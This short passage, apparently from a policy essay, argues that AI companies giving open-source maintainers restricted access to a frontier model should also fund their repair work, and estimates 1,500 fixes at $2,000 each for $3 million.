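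Maintainers of widely used open-source code need both time and money. Few would buy a frontier model, and everyone can use their repairs for free, so giving them a head start and pay does the most to correct underinvestment. An AI company that gives maintainers a restricted model should also pay for enough hours to fix the severe flaws before the company's lead is likely to end. In the example above, 1,500 such repairs at $2,000 each would cost $3 million.
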